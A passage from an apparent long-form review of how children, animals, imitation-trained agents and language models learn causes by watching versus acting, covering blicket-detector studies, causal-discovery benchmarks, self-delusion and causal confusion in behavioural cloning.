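*Mind the Gap* (Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2012) removed the need to act by measuring only how long toddlers looked at a scene. Such experiments assume that children look longer at things they don't expect. The block slid behind a screen, and the aeroplane then either spun or stayed still. When the screen was removed, the block was either touching the base or some distance from it. Someone who thinks the block makes the aeroplane spin by touching the base should be surprised if the aeroplane spins without contact, or if it stays still despite contact.

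Toddlers looked longer at these two mismatches only if the block was already moving when it came into view. If they had seen it start by itself, where it ended up made no detectable difference to how long they looked.

The researchers suspected that toddlers who saw a block that was already moving thought someone had pushed it. To test this, they removed the barrier at the edge of the stage to reveal a hand. Toddlers who had seen the block start by itself looked for 17.6 seconds on average, compared with 10.0 seconds for those who had seen it emerge already moving. The second group seems to have expected a person there.

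Causal wording also changed what toddlers found surprising. When the block started moving by itself, toddlers looked longer at the mismatches if the experimenter had said "The block can make it go", but not if she had said "Here's my block".

These results count against the idea that toddlers understand the block but can't plan the push. They also make it less likely that a self-moving block confuses them, because the block moved by itself in the causal-wording version too. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the difference between the hidden-agent and self-moving versions only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and toddlers can look longer for reasons other than surprise.

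### Is the early idea of cause limited to agents?

By eight months, infants treat hands differently from objects. In a study by Muentener and Carey (2010), *Infants' causal representations of state change events*, infants of that age saw either a hand or a toy train disappear behind a screen, after which a box broke apart. They expected the hand to have touched the box but had no such expectation about the train, though they did accept a train as the cause of another object's motion.

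Meltzoff found a similar preference with a toy dumbbell that came apart. Some 18-month-olds saw three still views of the toy, first whole, then in two pieces, then whole again. They were no more likely to pull it apart than infants who had only seen it whole. But when a person held the toy in each view, with a blank expression and no visible effort, significantly more infants pulled it apart.

In another version, hidden magnets separated and rejoined the dumbbell in full view. Fifteen-month-olds didn't pull it apart more than usual, but half of them put it back several times on the box that held the magnets. Meltzoff takes this as a sign that they saw no role for their own actions. They could equally have been trying to make the event happen again, which would have been sensible because the magnets worked only at that spot.

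The claim that toddlers can't think of causes without agents is too strong, since direct contact and causal wording both helped when the block moved by itself. Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012) found another exception in *Giving the Giggles*. They repeated the original experiment but, for some toddlers, replaced the aeroplane with a puppet that laughed when the block touched the base. Among toddlers tested on their own action, all 15 expected the puppet to laugh, while 5 of 15 expected the aeroplane to spin.

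The laughing puppet may just have been more exciting than the aeroplane. To test this, the researchers added a laughing puppet to the aeroplane version as a spectator. It laughed before each trial, but only 6 of 15 toddlers expected their action to work. In another version, they blindfolded the laughing puppet and put a wall between it and the blocks. Only 5 of 15 toddlers then expected their action to work, as we would expect if they thought the puppet was laughing at what it saw.

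This shows that toddlers can reason about causes when an agent doesn't start the sequence, but a puppet is still an agent of a kind, so they may still need one to be involved. Toddlers may accept that a person can react to something across the room but doubt that a block can affect an aeroplane through a wire that doesn't visibly change.

### Are they just copying?

In one of Meltzoff's best-known experiments, an adult bent down and touched a box with his forehead, which made it light up. When 14-month-olds got the box, 67 per cent of them did the same, compared with none of the infants who hadn't seen the demonstration. This looks like copying without much thought about causes, since a hand is the more obvious tool, but a later version suggests that infants also expected the effect. In that version, touching the box with the forehead lit up a second box two feet away, and infants who touched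 the first box turned at once to watch the second.

Copying also can't explain what infants do after watching a failure. Eighteen-month-olds watched an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but his hands slipped off the ends. The infants then pulled it apart themselves, often by other means, such as pushing outward on the inner faces of the end pieces. When Meltzoff secretly glued the toy together, infants' hands slipped just as the adult's had, but they kept trying different grips, and about 90 per cent looked up at an adult within two seconds of failing. The infants seem to have been trying to produce the result the adult intended.

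When a mechanical device's pincers slipped off the dumbbell, infants were no more likely than usual to pull the dumbbell apart, but they did pull it apart after seeing the device succeed. So they could learn from an object's success, but they inferred an intended result from a failed attempt only when a person made it.

In the block experiment, one group of toddlers saw an adult move the block only once, and the toy failed to spin, so they had no successful action to copy. Nine of the 16 still expected the toy to spin when they pushed the block themselves. They must have combined what they had seen the block do by itself with what they had seen the adult do.

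Infants also choose which actions to copy. In *One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023), toddlers watched an adult do something to a puzzle box, such as spin a dial. A sticker came out, and the adult then did something else, such as push a button. Toddlers were more likely to try what the adult had done before the sticker appeared, even when that part of the box was disconnected from the sticker dispenser and farther from it than the other part.

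The 2015 follow-up by Waismeyer and colleagues used objects that worked only some of the time. An adult placed each of two objects on a box six times. One produced a marble four times and the other twice, and 23 of 32 toddlers chose the one that worked more often. Toddlers who were only copying the adult's movements would have had no reason to prefer either object. In a second experiment, both objects produced four marbles, but one took six tries and the other took 12. Here, 22 of 32 toddlers chose the object with the higher success rate. They may have been comparing rates, or just avoiding the object that had failed eight times. Waismeyer and Meltzoff (2017), in *Learning to make things happen*, also found that infants could learn physical and social causes by watching, and that unreliable causes were the hardest to learn.

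I think toddlers do treat other people's actions as interventions, though they sometimes copy more than they need to. Neither imitation alone nor a concept of cause restricted to agents explains all the results. But toddlers could treat an action as an intervention without checking whether it is one. None of these experiments tested a demonstrator like the one who pulls a lever only when a hidden lamp is lit, so they don't show whether toddlers would notice that the action was a poor test of the lever's effect.

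Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the toddlers' trust is reasonable, because when something consistently follows a deliberate action, the action is usually a more likely cause than something else that happened at the same moment. They also mention a researcher who, as a child, dropped a vase just before a city-wide power cut and worried that she had caused the outage.

### Comparisons with other animals

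An animal can distinguish between observing an event and causing it without being able to invent an intervention. Bonawitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that a light preceded both a tone and food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, but they were less likely to do so if they had produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever. This is the right response if the light causes both the tone and the food, just as forcing down a barometer needle won't bring a storm. Other researchers dispute this causal interpretation of the rats' behaviour.

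Inventing an action after seeing an effect seems to be harder. *Of babies and birds* (Taylor, Cheke and colleagues, 2014) tested New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, and two-year-olds on the same clear box. A block with a reward attached sat on a ledge inside. Pulling at the reward knocked the block onto a platform, which tipped and released a second reward. The researchers then put the block on the table outside. The crow or child now had to pick up the block and drop it through the correct one of six holes to get the reward.

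Sixteen of 22 children solved the problem, one of them before seeing the block fall. None of the five crows solved it, even though each had 100 attempts interspersed with 100 chances to see the block work. Three other crows learned the whole movement when the researchers rewarded each stage, so crows were physically able to do the task.

The comparison included only five crows, and some of the successful children tried a wrong hole first, so they may have used trial and error. The crows and children also caused the falls themselves by accident, so the experiment tested whether they could learn from a side effect of their own action, not of someone else's.

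Chimpanzees did better when they watched a person. Tennie, Völter and colleagues (2019), in *Chimpanzees use observed temporal directionality to learn novel causal relations*, adapted one of the 2012 experiments with toddlers. A person pressed one button just as juice began to flow, and another button two seconds after the juice started. Each press overlapped with the juice for two seconds, so only the order distinguished them. Of 17 chimpanzees, 13 chose the button that the person had pressed before the juice flowed on their first choice, and 14 did so on their second.

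In the next session the buttons swapped sides, and the figures fell to 6 and 7 of 17, probably because the chimpanzees' own experience of reward outweighed what they saw the person do. Any choice earned juice, so a chimpanzee that had chosen the left, for example, would have learned to keep choosing the left.

### Children who watch have also acted

Children are a poor model of a purely passive learner, because by the age of two they have spent many months grasping, dropping and pushing things. The experiments often include some practice too. Before the test with unreliable objects, Waismeyer and colleagues had every toddler place two other objects on the box, which taught them that their own actions could produce a distant effect.

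Much younger infants provide better evidence about watching alone. Liu and colleagues (2019) studied three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for objects and pick them up. The infants watched a person reach for an object that changed when the hand touched it. They looked longer when the hand took an unnecessarily roundabout path than when it took a direct one. This difference disappeared when the object changed after a delay and at a distance from the hand. So infants seem sensitive to whether a hand causes a change before they can do much with their own hands. However, looking longer doesn't show that they could produce the effect themselves, and the sensitivity may not come from watching alone, since three-month-olds have already moved their limbs and cried for attention.

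Infants might also learn to favour human causes from what they see. Cicchino, Aslin and Rakison fitted an infant with a head-mounted camera for *Correspondences between what infants see and know about causal and self-propelled motion* (2011). The infant saw people causing events about three times as often as people simply moving under their own power. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (2012) notes that many of the effects children observe come from other people's goal-directed actions. However, footage from a single infant can't establish that the preference is learned from experience.

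The classic evidence that acting matters comes from kittens. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reared pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements carried the other in a basket, so both saw similar things. The walking kittens later stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither at first, though they recovered after moving about freely in the light.

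Walk, Shepherd and Miller later questioned whether movement itself made the difference. In *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens* (1988), they argued that the carried kittens may have had little reason to pay attention. Kittens that couldn't walk about but had moving toys to watch also learned to avoid the drop. The carousel also tested whether kittens could use vision to guide their movements, so a kitten that failed to put out its paws may have lacked only that skill, not knowledge of causes.

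Acting seems to help infants remember what they have seen. Meltzoff showed two groups of 14-month-olds how to use unfamiliar objects, for example by shaking one to make a sound. One group went home without touching the objects, while the other tried them immediately. The next day, the infants who had tried the objects reproduced significantly more of the actions, although those who had only watched also remembered some. The infants who acted had also seen the effects more often, so extra exposure may explain part of their advantage.

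Watching also helps more when the learner can nearly do the task. Meltzoff placed a toy out of reach of infants aged 16 to 22 months and gave them a rake. Only 6 of the 80 infants who saw no demonstration of how to use the rake got the toy, compared with 20 of the 40 who did. Of these 40, 70 per cent of the older infants succeeded but only 30 per cent of the younger ones. The younger infants grabbed the rake confidently, but often didn't work out that its head had to go behind the toy.

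In that study the adult sat beside the infant, so both had the same view of the rake. Social contact may also help. Somogyi and Esseily (2014), in *Mimicry Enhances Observational Learning in 16-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants learned best from a rake demonstration if the adult had first imitated their play. Infants who had played alone beforehand didn't learn from the demonstration. A person in a recorded video can't respond to the viewer in this way.

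Acting also lets learners choose tests that resolve their own doubts. Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, studied this in adults but illustrate it with the example of a child testing batteries in a circuit with a light. If one good battery is enough to turn on the light, the child should test them one at a time. If the light needs two, the child has to try combinations to find the good ones, because no single battery will turn it on. They found that adults learned general rules of this kind from earlier problems and used them to choose better tests in new ones. Someone who could only watch another person test single batteries in the second circuit would see only failures, and couldn't ask them to try a pair.

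## Can a learner that only watches learn how to experiment?

A passive learner might acquire a method for finding effects and use it once it is free to act. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with artificial agents that trained on recordings of an expert's experiments by predicting what the expert did next, a technique called behavioural cloning. The agents acted for themselves only after this training, in systems with causal structures they had never encountered.

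### Why it could work in principle

Suppose a system has n variables connected by a causal graph without loops, and the agent can set any of them. Each training record shows an expert dealing with a different graph in two phases:

1. The expert sets every variable once, in turn, and sees what else changes.
2. The expert receives a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and uses the results to choose the best action.

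The first phase is easy to imitate because the sequence of actions is the same for every graph. An agent that has learned the sequence can carry it out on a new graph and get the same results the expert would have. In the second phase, the agent has to use those results to choose a good action. It can learn to do this from the records, which show what the expert did after many different sets of results.

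The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because by the second phase the agent has interventional data about the system. But even with enough information, the agent may use it badly. It may have learned a shortcut that works for the training graphs and fails on others. The expert's routine must also be thorough enough. For example, if two variables have an effect only in combination, the expert has to set both at once to reveal it.

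### A link missing from the training data

The first experiment used five variables, A to E, with a new graph and new effect strengths in every episode. The agent had five steps to explore, and at each step it could set one variable to 4 or −4. It then received a cue indicating which variable to maximise. The expert in the training records started with a random variable and worked through the rest in order.

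In the training graphs, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could correlate through a common cause. In the test graphs, D was always on the main route to E, and setting D was sometimes the best way to raise E. The agent had no built-in assumption that D works like the other variables, because each variable had its own fixed place in the input and its own actions.

The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Since cruder strategies can also earn some reward, the researchers compared its choices with four of them:

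- Repeat the action after which the target was highest.
- Repeat the action that changed the target most, reversing its sign if the target fell.
- Act on the variable that correlates most strongly with the target.
- Do the same after controlling for the other variables.

The agent's choices agreed with the optimal strategy significantly more often than with any of these.

An invented example shows how the first two rules can fail. In these systems, a variable whose inputs add up to a negative number takes only a fifth of that value. Suppose the inputs to E add up to 1.5 × D + 0.5 × A, and every variable starts each trial at 0. The agent tries D = −4, which gives −6, so E falls to −1.2. It then tries A = 4, and E rises to 2. Both rules now choose A = 4, but setting D to 4 would raise E to 6. An agent that has seen many such systems can learn that a small drop may indicate a large effect.

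Agents needed to train on many different graph structures to handle new ones well. The main experiment used 1,277. With 428, agents did less well on new structures, and with 195 they did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. Agents trained only on linear systems were fairly robust to non-linear ones, where they still earned over 75 per cent of the best possible reward.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained and tested agents that couldn't experiment. Some had no exploration phase, while others watched the new system run by itself before choosing an action. The agents that watched did better than those with no exploration phase, but both groups did much worse than agents that could intervene. So the successful agents found out that D affects E by setting D, not from the training records. They had learned passively to try this and how to use the result.

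### Experiments that require a choice

In the five-variable task, the expert's routine never varied, so copying it took no judgement about what to test. A second task had ten variables. In each episode, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert tested only those. The agents learned to do the same, setting each marked variable once, even for sets of five that they had never seen together. The correlational strategies did very badly because, with five irrelevant variables and only five experiments, at least one irrelevant variable is likely to line up with the target by chance.

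A third group of tasks replaced the list of numbers with images of a room containing objects. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features, unknown to the agent, determined the reward. If the feature was shape, for example, the agent earned a reward for picking up an object whose shape was unique. The agent could use a magic wand to change a feature of an object. It could turn one of several circles into a square, pick it up and see whether a reward followed. After three such trials the wand disappeared, and the agent had to choose between objects that were each unique in a different way.

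Agents that had only watched the expert could do this with new combinations of features. They also handled a harder version, in which the agent had to change one object and then pick up a different one. For instance, repainting one of two red objects leaves the other as the only red one. In training, at most two of the three features had this complication, but in the test all three did.

These agents also had to predict short explanations during training, such as a statement that shape was the correct feature and that the object was uniquely square. They learned much less well without this task. Explanations had a stronger effect in the confounded data described earlier, where the explanations almost completely determined which feature the agents later followed.

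This is consistent with the limits on confounded data, because the data included the explanations, which were not confounded. The agents learned the answer from someone who knew it rather than inferring it from the actions alone.

### A language model with four examples

The last experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next word. The researchers turned the wand game into text and put four example episodes in the prompt. The secret feature in the examples was always one of two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to play an episode in which the secret feature was the third one.

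Chinchilla succeeded when the examples included explanations of the results and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they contained only the actions and rewards. Either addition helped, and the two together were more reliable. The researchers tried ten prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on other episodes, so a typical prompt might work less well.

The choice of expert also mattered. The original expert always tested colour, then shape, then texture, even after finding the answer. When the researchers switched to an expert that stopped once it found the answer, the model did much worse, especially when texture was the feature missing from the examples. In that case, the examples left out what the learner most needed to see, because the expert never reached texture, which came last, and never showed more than one failed experiment.

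### Does ordinary video meet the conditions?

The results depend on several features of the training data, and ordinary video has few of them.

| In the 2023 experiments | In ordinary video |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator experiments, then pursues a goal | Mostly only the second part |
| The demonstrator's choices are nearly optimal | Often true of everyday tasks, seldom of experiments |
| The records cover many causal structures | Yes |
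| The records state every action | No |
| The learner can perform the same actions | Not if it has a different body |
| The learner sees all the variables, or clear signs of them | Often not |
| The system is small and has no feedback loops | Seldom |

Video does best on variety, since it shows people using an enormous range of objects. The missing action records have attracted the most research, because a learner that can't tell what the demonstrator did has no actions to clone. Even perfect action records would not solve the problem in the first row. A cook who turns a knob already knows what it does, so the video shows only the cook using that knowledge. An agent that learns from such footage is like the agents with no exploration phase, which did much worse.

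Some videos show people finding things out. Mechanics diagnose faults on camera, teachers demonstrate experiments, and toddlers press every button on a remote control. How much of this a learner sees depends partly on editing, because an editor who wants a short repair video will cut the mechanic's checks on parts that turned out to be fine. Chinchilla's results suggest that these failed attempts to find the fault may be valuable.

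The experts in the first two tasks also chose their tests without using information hidden from the learner. They randomly picked the first variable and whether to use 4 or −4. People who repair things, like the mechanics mentioned earlier, often act on cues that are missing from the video. An agent that copies their choices may later treat its own actions as evidence that someone suspected a particular fault, when no one did.

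### Why did behavioural cloning fail elsewhere?

A year earlier, behavioural cloning had failed on a similar problem. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a virtual version of the blicket detector, a machine from developmental psychology that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. One blicket is enough under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires at least two. The agent could test combinations of three objects with no time limit before a quiz on which were blickets. It gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, so a perfect score was 3 and guessing would average about 0.

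The researchers trained two kinds of imitator on the behaviour of a random agent, which in some cases had to run a minimum number of tests before the quiz. One was a simple network that copied actions. The other was a decision transformer, which takes earlier steps into account and chooses actions that it predicts will lead to a high score.

| Minimum tests before the quiz | Simple cloning | Decision transformer |
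|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 2.16 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 2.37 |

Without a minimum, the random agent had an even chance of going to the quiz at each step, so only one episode in eight lasted more than three steps. Agents that had learned the game by trial and error also tended to start the quiz too soon, and simple cloning of them scored at most 0.12. Both kinds of agent rarely experimented enough for an imitator to learn how to experiment.

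Adding more tests didn't help simple cloning either. Kosoy and colleagues explain that the same observation can require different actions under different rules. A network that responds only to the current observation can't use the results of earlier tests. The decision transformer can, but it also aims for a high score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

The failure is therefore consistent with the argument of Lampinen and colleagues, whose agents could remember the whole episode and had an expert who always experimented. It shows that a learner can't learn to experiment by cloning the actions of just any demonstrator.

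Young children did better in a similar virtual environment. Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, showed 85 four- and five-year-olds a video of two machines before letting them explore a third. Some children saw evidence that one machine followed the "or" rule and the other the "and" rule. They then tried an average of 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, compared with 3.8 for children who had seen ambiguous demonstrations. All groups first lit up the machine in under half a minute on average, but kept exploring for a few minutes. Seeing what kinds of rule were possible seems to have affected how widely the children searched, though nobody had shown them how to search the new machine.

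### Do language models choose informative experiments?

Text meets some of the conditions better than video does. A written account usually names the action, and a language model can perform the same action in a text game by writing its name. Scientific papers and debugging threads also describe failed tests. If any passive learner can learn to experiment, a language model is a likely candidate.

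Early results with language models were poor. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A program that always made the most informative move could identify the blickets every time, under both the "and" rule and the "or" rule. Language models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "and" rule than the "or" rule. Some models sometimes ruled out possibilities more slowly than an agent that moved at random.

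To find out whether the models chose bad tests or drew bad conclusions, the researchers gave them all the same records. Under the "and" rule, every model did better with the ideal program's tests than with tests chosen by GPT-4o, so poor choices were part of the problem. But even with ideal tests, only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. Most of the models therefore also misread good evidence.

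The preference for "or" rules may come from passive learning. Adults have it too, while four-year-olds are more willing to accept an "and" rule when the evidence supports one. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from text written mostly by adults. The resemblance between the models and adults doesn't prove this, but it would be expected if the models copy their demonstrators' mistakes along with their methods.

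Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, later gave a similar game with four objects to six language models and 102 adults, and found a wide range of ability. The table shows how often each found both the right objects and the right rule.

| | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| Human adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
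| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 was more accurate than the average adult but did not use especially few tests. There were 32 possible combinations of objects and rule, and each test had two outcomes, so a player needed at least five tests to be sure of finding the right combination. GPT-5 used about ten in the "and" games it solved, compared with 8.5 for the best human players.

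In the same study, another 102 adults each saw the tests and results of one of the active players. Under the "and" rule, 45 per cent of these watchers identified the right objects, compared with 69 per cent of the players. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12 per cent of them succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people benefit from seeing the result of the test they have just proposed. This may also be why GPT-4o did worse with interventions from another run, as described earlier.

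### Larger systems and limited budgets

The choice of experiment matters more when there are more variables and tests are costly. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) asked two models to recover causal graphs of four to seven variables from a small sample of observations and a few interventions. They compared the models with a standard program that infers what it can from the observations, then intervenes where the direction of an arrow remains unclear. The score is high only if most of the submitted arrows are correct and they include most of the true ones.

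| | Observations only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard program | 13.6 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |

Interventions tripled the program's score but did not help the language models. A random graph scored 23.6, about the same as GPT-5.4, partly because the true graphs had so many arrows that random guesses were often right.

Interventions did help in a different test, *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a model studies one imaginary crystal to predict the frequency of another. With six variables and observations only, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time but scored 0.47 out of 1 for recovering the causal graph. When it could also shift the crystal's properties, its accuracy fell to 80 per cent, but its graph score rose to 0.80. A model can therefore predict well without finding the mechanism,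 which is the gap between association and intervention that Pearl's hierarchy describes.

The weaker GPT-5 mini often stopped too soon. Its successful and failed runs both left about half of the permitted interventions unused, and the failed runs tended to end with a theory that contradicted data it had already collected. Making it check its theory against that data raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48 to 60 per cent.

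*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed diagnosis, from running 13 models through 3,802 episodes. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome while paying for each observation and experiment. The variables had random strings for names, so a model couldn't guess the answer from what it had read about similar things.

Finding direct causes takes a controlled experiment, which changes one variable while holding the others fixed. On the gas grill, for example, turning the knob changes how the meat cooks, so a test that only turns the knob makes it look like a direct cause. If someone holds the flame steady while turning the knob, the meat cooks as before, which shows that the knob affects the meat only through the flame.

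Claude Sonnet 4.6 could learn from controlled experiments but didn't run any itself. When the researchers supplied one for each variable, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments, it did so in 9. In another 15 runs, where it could see the whole graph and only had to measure the effects, it never ran a controlled experiment.

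Given more money, Sonnet mostly did more of what it had done before. When its budget was 125 times larger, its success rate rose from 17 to 78 per cent, but it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15 per cent of episodes. A simple program that tested each variable in turn while holding the others fixed succeeded in 299 of 300 trials, with a budget well below that maximum. The agents of Lampinen and colleagues learned a similar routine by imitation, but theirs did not hold the other variables fixed.

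Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5 per cent of errors to the design of experiments rather than to the conclusions drawn from them. This figure probably makes the models' reasoning look better than it is, because the scoring assigns each error to the first stage that went wrong. If a model never tests a variable, the scoring can't also record that it misread the evidence about that variable. The 14 out of 15 result is better evidence that Sonnet can draw the right conclusion from good data, though it covers one model and a small number of systems.

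Newer models can do much better. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes in all 15 systems of one test. Three other models ran none until the researchers added a five-step procedure to the prompt. They then ran between 2.7 and 4.5 experiments per episode and found the right causes 87, 73 and 40 per cent of the time. The procedure specified what kind of test to run, but the models still had to decide how many samples to collect and when they had enough evidence.

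These benchmarks mostly leave out the difficulties that make real observational data misleading. In *Causal Discovery Bench* and *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, no hidden variable affects two others. *CausalGame* (2026) points out that other tests of language models as experimenters also omit hidden confounders and selection bias, and it includes both. A high score on the simpler tests doesn't show that a model would check for a hidden common cause.

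### Pretraining and practice

Language models first learn passively, by predicting text that people wrote. Most then go through further training, some of it interactive, in which the model attempts tasks and successful behaviour is made more likely. Either stage could have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, and a test of finished models can't separate their effects.

Chinchilla is the clearest case of what pretraining can do alone. Without interactive training, it could follow a demonstrated method of experimenting and apply it to a feature that the demonstrations hadn't covered. But it only chose from short lists of options in a small game, and the prompt showed it the whole method, so it didn't have to invent one.

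The five-step procedure provides similar evidence. It changed nothing inside the three models, so they must already have been able to hold variables fixed and needed only a reminder. They could have learned this from textbooks during pretraining, but they also had later training, so the result doesn't establish where the ability came from.

Researchers disagree about how much interactive training adds in general. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) cites growing evidence that current methods mostly amplify abilities the pretrained model already shows some of the time. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes the question as unresolved and notes that some researchers argue such training produces real improvements. Amplification alone could matter a great deal for experimentation. If training took a model from holding variables fixed in one attempt out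 of twenty to doing so every time, the model would go from usually failing at these tasks to usually having the evidence it needs.

A direct test would give a model the same causal tasks before and after interactive training, and also give them to a copy that received an equal amount of extra passive training instead. Models trained to investigate causes often receive both kinds of training. *TRACE* (2026), for example, describes an agent that searches databases for the cause of a change. One version first imitated successful investigations by a teacher model and then practised on 4,472 tasks of its own. The imitation stage taught it how to use its tools over several steps and what a valid investigation looks like. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned much the same from their expert.

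In difficult cases, the researchers gave the teacher hints about the true cause but removed them from the prompts the student saw. A student that copies such a teacher may learn to settle on a cause before it has any evidence, because this always seemed to work in the records.

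## What goes wrong when a model trained on others' actions starts to act?

A student model whose teacher received hints is one case of a wider problem. A demonstrator's recorded actions reflect what the demonstrator knew. When a model trained on those records acts, its own actions reflect only what it knows, which may be much less. If it still treats those actions as evidence about the world, the error is called self-delusion. Causal confusion is a different failure, in which the model relies on something that accompanied the demonstrator's actions but didn't cause them. It can occur even when the model sees everything the demonstrator saw.

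### Two boxes and a prize

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain self-delusion with an example of two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

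The model predicts well as long as the expert chooses the box. It gives each box a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it chooses using its 50:50 prediction and happens to pick box 1. Before it looks inside, how likely is the prize to be there?

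- With the pick treated as an observation: P(prize in 1 | pick 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.
- With the pick treated as an intervention: P(prize in 1 | do(pick 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

In the first calculation, 1 is the chance that the *expert* would pick box 1 if the prize were there, and 0 is the chance if it weren't. These numbers don't apply to the model, which picks box 1 half the time wherever the prize is. The second calculation uses the model's own chances, which are equal, so they cancel out and the pick doesn't change the probability that the prize is in box 1. The first calculation predicts that the model will never find a frog, but if it plays a thousand times it will find about 500, as the second predicts.

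The prize's location is a confounder here, like the hidden lamp in the lever example, but now the imitator is misreading its own action.

Opening the box reveals the truth, but feedback is often less clear, so the mistake may do harm. Another example from Ortega and colleagues has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

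Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. This should count against machine 3, because an inferior machine is three times as likely as the best one to pay nothing. But the expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best than if it is not. An imitator that treats its own choice like the expert's will multiply the odds that machine 3 is the best by six for the choice and divide them by three for the failure. This doubles the odds, raising the probability from 20 to 33 per cent. The correct calculation counts only the failure and gives 8 per cent. Each further failure on machine 3 doubles the imitator's odds again.

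Ortega and colleagues ran this imitator three times for 20 rounds, with machine 1 set as the best. One run chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. Another settled on machine 2, and the third found machine 1. In three more runs, the imitator treated past choices as interventions. It tried more machines at first, then chose machine 1 in 14 of the 15 final rounds (the last five of each run). Six runs are only a demonstration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

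A similar problem arises when a language model continues its own text. People who write "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" have usually seen the menu, so in the training data the sentence is good evidence of what the restaurant serves. If the model produces the sentence as a guess, the guess becomes part of its input, and the model may treat it as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer corrects it. They add that training a new model on such output would reinforce the error.

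Asking a model for a good result can also cause errors. The decision transformer described earlier is given a high score as its target. Choosing that target is an action, but a model that treats the target as an observation will infer that hidden conditions are favourable. For example, if drivers in the records made good time mainly when the road ahead was clear, such a model will treat a request for good time as evidence that the road is clear.

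### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

The standard illustration of causal confusion comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Two identical networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes:

pedestrian → braking → light on

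Braking turns on the light, but because braking lasts a while, a lit light also predicts that the driver will be braking in the next moment. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 video frames in every 200, and the light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it matches the driver 99 per cent of the time. A rule based on spotting pedestrians could easily match the driver less often, since a pedestrian is harder to recognise than a light.

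The rule fails completely once the network is driving. The light is off, so the network doesn't brake, and because it doesn't brake, the light stays off. Testing the network on more recordings of the expert wouldn't reveal the problem, because in those recordings the light is also on when the expert brakes.

More input can make a network perform worse. An extra input gives it another way to match the recordings, and the easiest way may work only while the expert is in control.

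De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One set of networks received the expert's previous action as input, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. For the other set, the researchers removed this information or replaced it with noise. Both sets predicted the expert's actions on new recordings almost perfectly. The networks without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the networks that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

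The researchers added that clue deliberately, but a car's recent path can reveal past actions without an added clue. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study of driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. But when the networks drove, the one without the path went nearly twice as far and had about half as many collisions.

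De Haan and colleagues considered a standard method for working out which inputs matter from the recordings alone. It looks for inputs that still help predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In one of the control tasks, this method would have rejected every input, including the true causes, because the previous state and action almost entirely determined the current state, which therefore added hardly any information. They concluded that the learner had to intervene.

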